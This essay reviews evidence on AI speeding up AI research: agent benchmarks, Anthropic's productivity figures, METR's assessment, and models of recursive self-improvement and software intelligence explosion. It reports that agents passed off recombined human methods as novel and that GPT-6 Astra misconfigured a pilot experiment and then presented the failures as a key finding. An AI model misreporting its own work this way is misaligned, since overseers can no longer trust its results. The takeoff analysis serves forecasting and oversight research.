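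Lyu and colleagues also tested two versions of the instructions, one asking agents to invent a method and the other asking them to get the best result by ordinary engineering. They conclude that tuning is easier for agents than invention, but this was mainly true of the weaker models. The two strongest did about equally well under both instructions. Experts who read the submissions found that all the agents mostly recombined parts of the human methods and presented the combination as new. When the agents did introduce a new component, they seldom explained why it should help.

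More computing did not solve the problem. In one experiment, an automated search generated many variants of a method and kept the best, judging by results from only two of the three settings. Scores in those two held steady or rose, while scores in the third fell. Ordinary revision by the agents gave a better result. For most models, especially the strong ones, revision also narrowed the gap between familiar settings and an unfamiliar one, so at least some of the improvement generalised.

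Another experiment gave agents more control over their research in five pre-training tasks. They could divide the computing for two full test runs among as many as 20 smaller runs, choosing the model size and amount of text for each. Human researchers work similarly, trying ideas on small models before training a large one. Only GPT-5.4 improved, using little of the available computing, while Claude Opus 4.6 used a lot and did worse. This suggests that choosing informative experiments is a separate difficulty from having ideas.

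### Changes to how a model learns

*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks more directly at what agents choose to change. An agent receives the code from one of ten research projects, each using a different type of training algorithm, and has four hours on one GPU to improve the algorithm. It submits only code, which the evaluators run from scratch for up to 12 hours. They then measure the resulting model with a test that the agent could not use.

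A score of 0.1 means the submission matched the project's original algorithm, and 1 is the theoretical best. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average, 0.250, which closes roughly 17% of the gap between the two. The average for all six systems was 0.166. Failures lower these averages only slightly, because a submission that does worse than the original algorithm can lose at most 0.1 points, while a perfect one gains 0.9. Of 290 attempts, 124 did worse than the original algorithm or produced no usable result. As in RSI Bench, the scale does not mark human performance, and Chi and colleagues say their baseline does not show it either.

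A language model sorted 263 submissions by the kind of change they made. The 141 that changed only how the training run was carried out, such as its length or the size of its steps, averaged 0.126. The 122 that changed how the model being trained learns, for example by replacing its loss function, averaged 0.226.

Agents attempted the deeper changes much more often when they had more time to reason. At the lowest reasoning setting, 8% of submissions changed how the model learns, compared with 64% at the highest, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. A model's low score at a low reasoning setting may therefore reflect the changes it chose to attempt more than its ability.

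Agents that changed the algorithm may not have scored higher because of the change. Chi and colleagues point out that stronger systems changed it more often and might have scored higher anyway. Almost half of the gap in average scores also comes from a single task, in which a model learns to solve puzzles by trial and error. Without that task, the averages are 0.182 and 0.128.

The winning submissions on the puzzle task also show why a high score can be a poor sign of a general discovery. The agents generated many puzzles, labelled each step with the best move, and trained the model to copy those moves. Several reached a perfect score, but the method works only when someone can already compute the best move. Developers use trial and error mostly when they cannot compute it, so the method would do little to improve a future model.

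A submission on pruning raises a similar doubt. Pruning removes parts of a model to make it smaller, and the original algorithm does this in one pass with no further training. The agent changed the rule for choosing what to remove, then added two rounds of training to repair the damage. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell from 53.4 to about 13. Some of that improvement came from the extra training, and the score does not show how much came from the new rule.

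AI4AI-Bench is the better test of whether an agent changed the algorithm, and MLS-Bench of whether the change works elsewhere. A convincing test of self-improvement would need to measure both and compare agents with human researchers on the same tasks.

### Work that the tests leave out

In RE-Bench and all four of the newer tests, agents work on a problem that someone else chose. A research team has to decide whether a problem deserves six months of work, and may not learn for a long time whether it chose well. The shadow evaluations came closer to this by giving agents an open question, but people chose that question too.

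The tests are also tiny by the standards of AI companies. Twelve H100-hours is enough to train only a small model, and methods that help small models often don't help larger ones. Lyu and colleagues reduce this risk by shrinking a task only if the known human methods still rank in their published order at the smaller size. This is a reasonable check on the task, but it cannot guarantee that a new method will hold up at larger sizes. OpenRSI, an early-stage project with academic and industry partners, plans much larger tests. Its sample pre-training task takes 18,432 H100-hours per run, over 1,500 times the limit in RSI Bench, and even that is for models of no more than about 2.5 billion parameters. Tests on this scale will be too expensive to repeat often, which will make it harder to separate skill from luck.

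Large training runs also require coordination. Many teams want to change the next model, and two changes that each help alone may interfere when combined. Someone has to divide the computing power, settle disagreements and decide which changes are safe enough to include in a run that may be very expensive. A benchmark that gives one agent one small problem does not test this coordination.

It also leaves out the help an agent would normally get. A researcher at an AI company can stop an agent that is wasting its budget, suggest a better experiment or notice that a good result came from repeated runs. The acceleration that METR estimated at Anthropic came from people and AI systems working together. An agent that scores poorly alone may still save such a team a lot of time.

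## From test scores to faster research

How much time an agent saves a research team depends on the rest of the team's work, which no benchmark score includes. In Anthropic's test of speeding up a small model's training code, Claude Opus 4 made the code run about three times as fast in May 2025. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast, a level Anthropic calls superhuman. These results don't show that research at Anthropic became many times faster, because speeding up code is only one of the things its researchers do.

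### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a computation helps only as much as that part's share of the total time allows. The same arithmetic applies to a research project:

Overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes 80 days of the work ten times faster but leaves the other 20 unchanged. The project now takes 8 + 20 = 28 days, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so the speedup cannot exceed five times.

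After the change, the unassisted work fills 20 of the 28 days. Making the AI's part a hundred times faster instead of ten would save only about a week more, while halving the unassisted part would save ten days. The work that benchmarks leave out, such as choosing the question and deciding which results to trust, therefore matters more to research speed as AI gets better at the rest. AI can also add to the unassisted work. If people need ten extra days to check what the agents did, the project takes 38 days and the speedup falls to 2.6.

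The law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. But researchers who can get code with almost no effort may run ten experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. Measuring research speed therefore requires evidence from workplaces.

### Trials with programmers

METR ran the best-known experiment in early 2025. It recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

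The slowdown finding is out of date because the developers used models that are now more than a year and a half old. But their misjudgement still matters, because much of the later evidence comes from asking people how much AI helps them.

METR began a larger trial later in 2025 and found it increasingly hard to run. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay. Some declined to take part, and others did not submit the tasks they most wanted AI's help with. AI made less difference on the remaining tasks, so the trial probably understated its benefit. Developers had also started running several agents at once, which made it unclear how many hours they spent on each task. In February 2026 METR announced that it would change the trial's design. The developers' reluctance suggests that the tools had become more useful, although the first trial showed that people can like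 a tool that slows them down.

### Eight times as much code

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic also uses 2021–2025 as the baseline, but 2024 is better because output per engineer was flat until the start of 2025. Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity and that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

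Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the figure implies about research uplift, or how much faster people work with AI than without it. An uplift of three means AI is as useful as having every researcher do everything three times as fast. That would help more than tripling the number of researchers, who would have to divide up the work and coordinate.

In Kwa's simplest model, researchers used to spend half their time on coding:

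Research output = (code)^0.5 × (everything else)^0.5

In Kwa's model, if the amount of code rises eightfold and everything else stays the same, research output rises by a factor of 2.8, the square root of eight. Amdahl's law would allow at most a doubling, because coding was only half the work. The increase is larger in Kwa's model because extra code can substitute for some of the other work.

Kwa argues for allowing this. If the other work were a strict bottleneck, researchers could do only twice as much of it even if coding took no time. They could therefore use only twice as much code, but Anthropic's staff produced eight times as much.

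The argument fails if much of the extra code is worth little. AI tends to write longer programs for the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code on tasks where they could use AI. A middle value of 1.83 would make the real increase at Anthropic about 4.4 times and the uplift about 2.1. If half of the remaining code were also useless, the uplift would be about 1.5. Kwa's central estimate is roughly 2.5, but some colleagues at METR think Kwa relies too much on a single measure.

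One of Anthropic's examples shows how hard it is to value the extra code. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated the job would have taken a person four years. But without AI nobody would have spent four years on it, so the fixes were useful but didn't save the company four years of work.

### What the staff report

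In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower but finds the general claim plausible.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is more doubtful. It takes the claim literally, to mean that AI helped Anthropic as much as if all its technical staff did four hours of work in every hour, including in meetings and while thinking, and considers this very unlikely. Part of the disagreement may come from the question, because someone who writes four times as much code may honestly report four times the output even if their research moves much less than four times as fast.

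In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey Anthropic had used in an earlier risk report provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing. It also cited its own research on how badly people calibrate such answers.

OpenAI's account is harder to compare with these figures. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects the company to have an automated AI researcher by 2028. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) regards the evidence of acceleration at Anthropic as consistent with what OpenAI has been saying. Neither the target date nor this general statement gives a rate to compare with Anthropic's.

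### Most of a job is not the whole job

Epoch AI tested AI on its own employees' work in a project called the Epoch Automation Reports. It gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used the standards they would apply to a colleague (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to AI.

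The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65%. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. In November, Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the standard for an employee's work.

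A draft that scores 65% may still save time. If a task takes a person ten hours, and checking and repairing the AI's version takes four, the person is 2.5 times as fast even though the AI failed the task. But Hong and colleagues point out that models may be earning their points on the easier parts. Errors like the one in the pilot experiment are also hard to spot without going through the whole setup, so checking can take nearly as long as doing the work.

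The average also excludes the clearest success, a basic chart-making task. Epoch removed it from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. RSI Bench's score likewise excludes tasks that AI can already do.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Code counts and surveys measure activity. In an assessment published on 5 November 2026, METR instead examined the result of that activity, which is how fast Anthropic's models improve.

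According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training, staff numbers and the use of AI. The data covered unreleased models, but METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free, mostly to analyse data.

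METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Bot Mutiny gives several estimates from it:

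| Estimate from the index | Growth since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range under other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

If the main estimate is right, Anthropic made roughly two years of progress, at the old rate, in one year.

METR then guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It called this guess substantially uncertain and thought that other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. It also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year.

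Outsiders can check only some of this because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that the index results are public but the reasons for the 80% figure are not. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment and has not seen the full version.

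The hidden evidence does not necessarily settle the matter. METR describes much of it as open to several interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. But METR does not seem to have merely confirmed its own expectations, since according to Mowshowitz its team had not expected substantial acceleration.

Anthropic's own estimate was similar. Its public risk report in August described a significant speedup from AI, but less than a doubling. A private version was less definite, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate was just under two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also found a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's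 Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the company's July models might already have crossed an early warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The two estimates support each other less than they seem to, because both come largely from Anthropic's data.

### How much help a doubling would take

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger uplift for each researcher, because researchers' work is only one input. Cotra works backwards from the doubling in three steps.

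Models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods. Suppose each used to contribute half of the progress. If the total rate of progress doubles while computing power for training grows at its old rate, better methods must contribute three times as much as before (2 − 0.5 = 1.5, compared with 0.5). Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

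Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, and computing power for experiments follows its previous trend, progress on methods rises with the square root of the researchers' work. Doubling progress then takes four times the work, and tripling it takes nine times.

Faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Allowing for this, Cotra estimates the current uplift at about 10. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

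The agreement between those two figures is weaker support than it looks. Self-reports have been badly wrong before, and the calculation depends on what happened to the computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it would have grown too. A company whose researchers suddenly have many more ideas ready to test has a strong incentive to give them more chips. Tadepalli uses this model:

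Progress on methods = (research work)^0.55 × (computing for experiments)^0.45

If AI multiplies research work and the company multiplies computing for experiments by the same factor, progress on methods rises by that factor too. Tripling progress then takes an uplift of three, compared with nine under Cotra's assumption. An uplift of three is close to the 2.8 in Kwa's simplest model, though Kwa was describing an earlier period.

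Some of the acceleration would also come from the extra computing. In Tadepalli's model, research work accounts for 55% of the combined gain. AI's own contribution would therefore be 55% of METR's 80%, or 44% of the acceleration.

Tadepalli infers the growth in experiments from Anthropic's incentives, but chips may have been too scarce or expensive for the company to act fully on those incentives. AI could also be given some of the credit for the extra computing, if Anthropic ran more experiments because AI had made them worth running. The lower figure is the right one for a software intelligence explosion, because such an explosion involves no extra chips.

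### Other explanations for the acceleration

Lorica reports that METR saw Anthropic's data on the computing power used to train its models and was confident that faster growth in it does not explain the acceleration. Tadepalli's argument is about the computing power used for experiments, which is a different quantity.

A change in training methods is a more serious possibility, because it has happened before. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. Around then, developers began to build reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and to rely more on reinforcement learning. Agents were not yet doing much research, so the pace of progress can nearly double without them. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so it already includes this faster growth, and the latest acceleration comes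 on top of it. But another improvement in training could have the same effect, and METR accepts that factors other than AI help probably mattered in late 2025.

The index itself may overstate how much more useful models have become, because most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. If a developer trained harder for such tasks, its score would rise faster than its models' usefulness. Epoch's own tests give some reason for this concern, since the two highest-scoring models on its index both fell short of its standard for employees.

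The drop from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models is harder to interpret. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is not real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case its own record could be the better guide. The public evidence is not enough to tell which is right. It is stronger for some acceleration than for a doubling, and weakest for AI's 80% share.

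### Why agents can fail alone and still speed up research

Agents working without people wrote papers that experts rejected, and they did poorly on RSI Bench and InnovationEval. A laboratory that uses such agents can still move faster, mainly because an agent can speed up a researcher's work without being able to do all of it. Suppose an agent does 70% of a project ten times as fast as a person and cannot do the other 30%. It will fail every test that requires the whole project, but a researcher who uses it and does the rest will finish about 2.7 times as fast.

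This explanation has the best evidence. In the shadow evaluations, the agents did the engineering well but failed because they chose poorly what to test and when to give up. A researcher can make those choices in a few minutes a day. One Anthropic employee describes this division of work, in which people have the ideas and models implement and test them about ten times as fast as before.

Models may also be starting to help researchers choose what to do next. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher's session with Claude had gone off course, and asked models what they would have done next. A Claude judge that knew how each session ended preferred the suggestions of the best model of November 2025 in 51% of cases, and those of Mythos Preview, in April 2026, in 64%. Because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had made a mistake, this doesn't show that the models have better judgement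 than researchers. The improvement between models is more informative, if the judge is reliable.

A second explanation is that companies have stronger models than the public does. METR's data confirm that such models exist, and Mowshowitz reports that adding the recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Most of the measured acceleration was visible with public models alone, but the internal models make it harder to argue that progress jumped once, when Mythos appeared, and then returned to its old pace.

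Companies can also spend far more on running their models. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, puts the difference at "like 10,000x", an offhand figure with no calculation behind it. An Anthropic experiment gives better evidence that spending can matter. Agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000.

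People had chosen that problem and built the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. The unspent budgets in the shadow evaluations and the automated search in MLS-Bench suggest that more money also helped little where the agents lacked a good measure of success. Heavy spending probably explains some of the difference on problems where a program can score each attempt, but much less of it on open questions.

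METR's main finding is also about well-specified tasks. Anthropic's models could improve at such tasks twice as fast as before and still be poor at choosing a research question. The weak results on open-ended research and the fast growth of the index would then both be correct, and neither could be used to predict the other.

### Measuring automation directly

Benchmarks, code counts and surveys are all indirect ways to find out how much research AI is doing. Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics in March 2026 that companies, governments and outside groups could track. Some still concern what AI can do, including randomised trials that compare people with AI systems. Others come from a company's accounts and records:

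| Metric | How it helps |
|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | Shows which work people still do and where it piles up |
| How computing power is divided | Helps to separate AI's contribution from that of extra experiments |
| Capital share of research spending | Shows whether money is moving from salaries to computers |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Shows how much authority people have handed over |
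| Later checks on whether oversight worked | Counts the errors that got past human review |

The first two would help with the disputes about Anthropic. For example, if coding and other research work can barely replace each other, one version of Kwa's model implies that Anthropic's researchers now spend only about 3.5% of their time coding. Kwa finds that implausibly low, and a record of working hours would show whether the figure is right. Figures for computing would show whether experiments grew in step with the help from AI, as Tadepalli assumes.

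Chan and colleagues do not expect any single metric to be enough. Greater use of AI for important decisions could be harmless if the AI makes few mistakes, but it is a serious concern if defects in the AI's work are also rising. They also want companies to measure safety research separately from research that makes models more capable, because AI may speed up one more than the other. Safety research may be harder to speed up because safety is harder to measure.

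Data on headcount and how spending is divided are fairly easy to collect. Time records take more effort, and finding the errors that reviewers missed takes the most. Companies regard much of this information as commercially sensitive, so the paper suggests that governments set up confidential reporting and perhaps publish only industry totals.

Using any of these figures requires a list of the tasks that make up AI research. Chan and colleagues roughly follow a 2024 inventory by Owen of Epoch AI, which covers generating and ranking ideas, designing and running experiments, and analysing the results. The list has to be detailed. For example, starting a large training run may take a single command, but people then have to watch it for signs of failure and step in, and in March there was little evidence of how well AI could do this. An inventory with the hours spent on each task would supply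 the missing number in Amdahl's law, the share of the work that AI has made faster. It would need regular updates, because researchers who hand over one task may spend the time on a new one, such as checking the agents' experiments.

Anthropic has since proposed measuring how much of its AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power, and it has published a first set of figures for all three. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also describes a plan to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. These evaluators could check the figures. Comparing Anthropic with its competitors would be harder, because the share of research that AI performs depends on what each company counts as a task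 and how much human correction it allows before it stops crediting the AI.

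## The feedback loop from AI research to takeoff

Even if AI did all of a laboratory's research, progress would not necessarily keep accelerating. Replacing human researchers would bring a jump in speed, because a company can run far more copies of a model than it can hire people. After that, progress would accelerate only if research capacity grew faster than the difficulty of finding each new improvement.

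Automating AI research could greatly increase the labor available for it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. If an AI researcher needs 500,000 tokens for a day's work, that is enough to do the work of 20 million researchers. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and it assumes that an AI as good as a top researcher would cost no more to run than today's models.

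The first system to reach parity may need a lot of computing to do an expert's work. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), consider one that needs thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates the initial speed-up at 2 to 32 times the pace of 2020–2024, with a median of 8.

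### The simplest model

Let A be the quality of AI software, scaled so that when A doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research. Let R be cumulative research effort, the total of all research up to now. The model has two parts:

A = R^r

Research per month is proportional to A

The second line completes the feedback loop, because better software means a larger AI workforce. The exponent r, called the returns to research effort, is the number of times A doubles each time R doubles.

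To double A, the AI workforce has to multiply R by 2^(1/r). Each doubling of A therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but the workforce is also twice as large. Dividing one by the other gives the change in time:

Time for a doubling = 2^(1/r − 1) × time for the previous doubling

If the first doubling takes 12 months, the model gives these results:

| r | Each doubling time, relative to the last | First four doublings (months) | What happens |
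|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 12, 16, 22, 29 | Progress slows |
| 1 | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Progress stays steady |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5 | Doublings converge after about 110 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | Doublings converge after about 41 months |

The lengths of the doublings add up to a finite total, which for r = 2 is 12/(1 − 0.71), or about 41 months. Taken literally, the model implies that the software would then be infinitely good. But there is a limit to what software can do on a fixed stock of chips, and r must fall to zero as the software approaches it. The model can therefore be useful only up to some earlier point.

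The distance to that limit matters most when r is only slightly above 1. In this model, progress becomes ten times as fast once A has grown by a factor of 10^(r/(r − 1)). That is a hundredfold improvement if r is 2 and a millionfold one if r is 1.2. If nobody can make software a million times better on the same chips, an r of 1.2 would produce some acceleration but never a tenfold one.

Software can still improve dramatically within a year when r is below 1. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which the initial jump has already cut the doubling time to one month. With r at 0.7, the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software becomes about 30 times better in a little under a year before progress slows further.

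Parity alone therefore does not determine whether takeoff follows. It lets AI replace researchers, which closes the feedback loop, but r depends on how quickly research problems get harder and on what else research needs. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a different model, in which the turning point is a balance between these forces, not a particular level of intelligence.

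### Estimates of r

The model already accounts for Thorstad's objection that ideas get harder to find. Even with r at 2, each doubling takes 1.4 times as much research as the one before. Progress fades only if the research needed for each doubling more than doubles. Chip companies, for example, have needed more and more research to keep improving their products, but Eth and Davidson cite estimates of r between 5 and 7 for computing hardware. They think these estimates may be somewhat too high.

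To estimate r for software, researchers compare its rate of improvement with the growth in research effort. Eth and Davidson calculate, for example, that a typical algorithm for large datasets has become 28% more efficient each year, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7%. Dividing the two gives an r of about 4, though they put little weight on it. They also report more careful estimates by Epoch AI:

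| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (a type of logic puzzle) | 3.5 |

For image recognition, which Eth and Davidson consider the most relevant of the five, the 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4. Chan, Winter and colleagues use newer estimates by Ho and Whitfill for three subfields of AI. The central values are between 1.2 and 1.9, but two of the three 90% intervals include values below 1, and the widest is 0.38 to 2.71.

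Chan, Winter and colleagues average these central estimates and calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. They assume that no other bottleneck appears and that software efficiency initially doubles every 4.5 months.

It also uses a more general model with a separate exponent for the number of researchers working at once. This exponent is set at 1.4, so doubling the workforce makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume an exponent of at most 1, because researchers get in each other's way and duplicate work. With the exponent at 1 and the same r, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. That is still fast, so the conclusion is much more sensitive to r than to this exponent.

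The estimates of r have serious weaknesses. Ho and Whitfill measure research effort by the number of people publishing in a field, which misses ideas borrowed from neighbouring fields. The estimates also track the cost of training a model of a given quality, while the size of an AI workforce depends on the cost of running one. Economists have tested this kind of model on growth of a few percent a year, but an AI workforce might grow a hundredfold in months. Many problems also have to be solved one after another, however many researchers there are.

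Other omissions make r look too low. Most estimates leave out improvements after pre-training and count a more capable AI researcher only as a larger number of ordinary ones. If a million mediocre researchers cannot do the work of one brilliant researcher, the estimates undervalue gains in ability.

Eth and Davidson raise their estimate to between 1 and 4 to allow for these omissions, then roughly halve it to between 0.5 and 2 because the supply of chips would be fixed. Forethought's other report gives a range of 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2, and about a 60% chance that progress accelerates after the initial jump. These adjustments rest mostly on judgement, so the median of 1.2 is weak evidence that r is above 1.

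### Is the loop already strong enough?

The estimates of r describe a world in which AI does all the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, instead ask whether today's partly automated loop could sustain an acceleration by itself, with no growth in staff or computing power. They multiply three quantities, and the loop is strong enough if the product exceeds 1:

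(software progress per unit of research growth) × (research growth per point of AI capability) × (points of capability per unit of software progress)

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. They put the first quantity at about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5, so doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The second must therefore be at least 1/6.5, which means each extra point has to make research at least about 15% more productive.

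Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the rate at 9%, based on reported productivity gains. At that rate, doubling software efficiency would make research about 1.5 times as productive, but the loop requires a doubling. They conclude that AI progress is not yet driving its own acceleration, but that the loop is getting stronger.

The gap between 9% and 15% is smaller than the uncertainty in the data. One estimate they list, which includes every stage of development, has software efficiency growing tenfold a year. Using that figure for the first quantity would lower the threshold to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough. But research inputs may also have grown faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

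### Computing power for experiments

In a software intelligence explosion, millions of AI researchers would have to share a fixed stock of chips for their experiments. If research output depends equally on labour and computing, rising with the square root of each, r has to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. None of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates is that high. This is the strongest reason to doubt that full automation would lead to takeoff without more chips.

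Some economists expect a tighter limit, because extra labour becomes less and less useful when nobody can test the ideas. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* illustrates this view with a standard formula from economics. With equal weights for labour and computing, it is:

Pace = (0.5 × labour^−0.2 + 0.5 × computing^−0.2)^−5

If computing stays at 1, the pace cannot exceed 32 times its starting value. The table compares this formula with the square-root rule, which has no ceiling.

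| Research labour, with computing fixed | Pace under the square-root rule | Pace with a ceiling of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.41 times | 1.40 times |
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 2.8 times |
| 1,000 times | 32 times | 10 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 1,000 times | 24 times |

The two rules give almost the same results when labour doubles but very different ones when it grows a thousandfold. A company could therefore see large benefits from AI researchers for years without learning whether there is a ceiling. Even with a ceiling, progress could be many times faster than today for a while, but once research effort stopped growing, harder problems would gradually slow it.

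In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well labour can replace computing. In their baseline model, the two replace each other easily, so a shortage of chips need not stop the feedback loop. In a second model, which assumes that useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, extra labour adds almost nothing without extra computing. The same limited data support opposite conclusions, depending on whether that assumption holds.

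Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing needed for experiments. If someone could train a model as good as GPT-3 on a laptop, any researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size. AI researchers could also design experiments more carefully and stop them as soon as the answer was clear. Some work, such as improving scaffolds, needs little computing.

The first reply fails under Whitfill and Wu's second model. If software becomes ten times as efficient, a company can train a better model with the same chips. An experiment that has to be a tenth of the size of the main training run then needs as much computing as before. The other replies still hold, but they depend on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing. This suggests that small experiments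 can be informative, but predicting how a known method will perform at a larger size is easier than finding out which new method will work best at that size.

### Methods that show their value only at scale

Some methods help large models much more than small ones. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would have shown only a modest benefit over older designs in a test that used very little computing power.

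Each time companies built larger computers, their researchers could look for methods that had not been worth using before, starting with the easiest to find. With a fixed stock of chips, these easy discoveries would run out, even if there were no shortage of experiments. Estimates of r based on past data would then be too high, because they credit researchers with progress that larger computers made possible. Gundlach and others, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, estimate that improvements in pre-training have made small models 1.5 times as efficient each year and the largest models 2.5 times as efficient.

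Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* weighs this problem against a mistake in some earlier analyses, which underestimated how fast software was improving. Correcting that mistake makes an explosion look more likely. Epoch AI considers the net effect unclear, because the evidence about scale is shaky and automated researchers might find a way around the problem.

### The length of each cycle

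The simple model treats improvement as continuous, so doublings can come arbitrarily close together. In practice, a company has to train or modify a system before that system can help build the next one. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord examines how this delay affects singular growth, where a quantity heads towards infinity at a fixed date, as software quality does in the model when r is above 1.

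Singular growth is impossible if there is a minimum cycle time. If every cycle takes at least three months, for example, there are at most four cycles a year. Each adds a finite improvement, so software quality is still finite after any number of years, however large the improvements become.

Singular growth requires infinitely many cycles to fit into a finite time, so the cycle time has to fall towards zero quickly enough. If the cycles take 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on, halving each time, they all fit into 24 months. If the nth cycle takes 12/n months, giving 12, 6, 4, 3 and so on, the cycle time still falls towards zero, but too slowly, and the total time grows without limit. The size of each improvement matters much less, and can even shrink from one cycle to the next, as long as the total improvement keeps growing without limit.

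Training time could limit the feedback loop early. In the example with r = 2, the fifth doubling takes three months, and Chan, Winter and colleagues note that a large training run can take that long or longer. To keep up with the example's pace after that, the company would have to make each new generation more than twice as good as the last or shorten its training runs.

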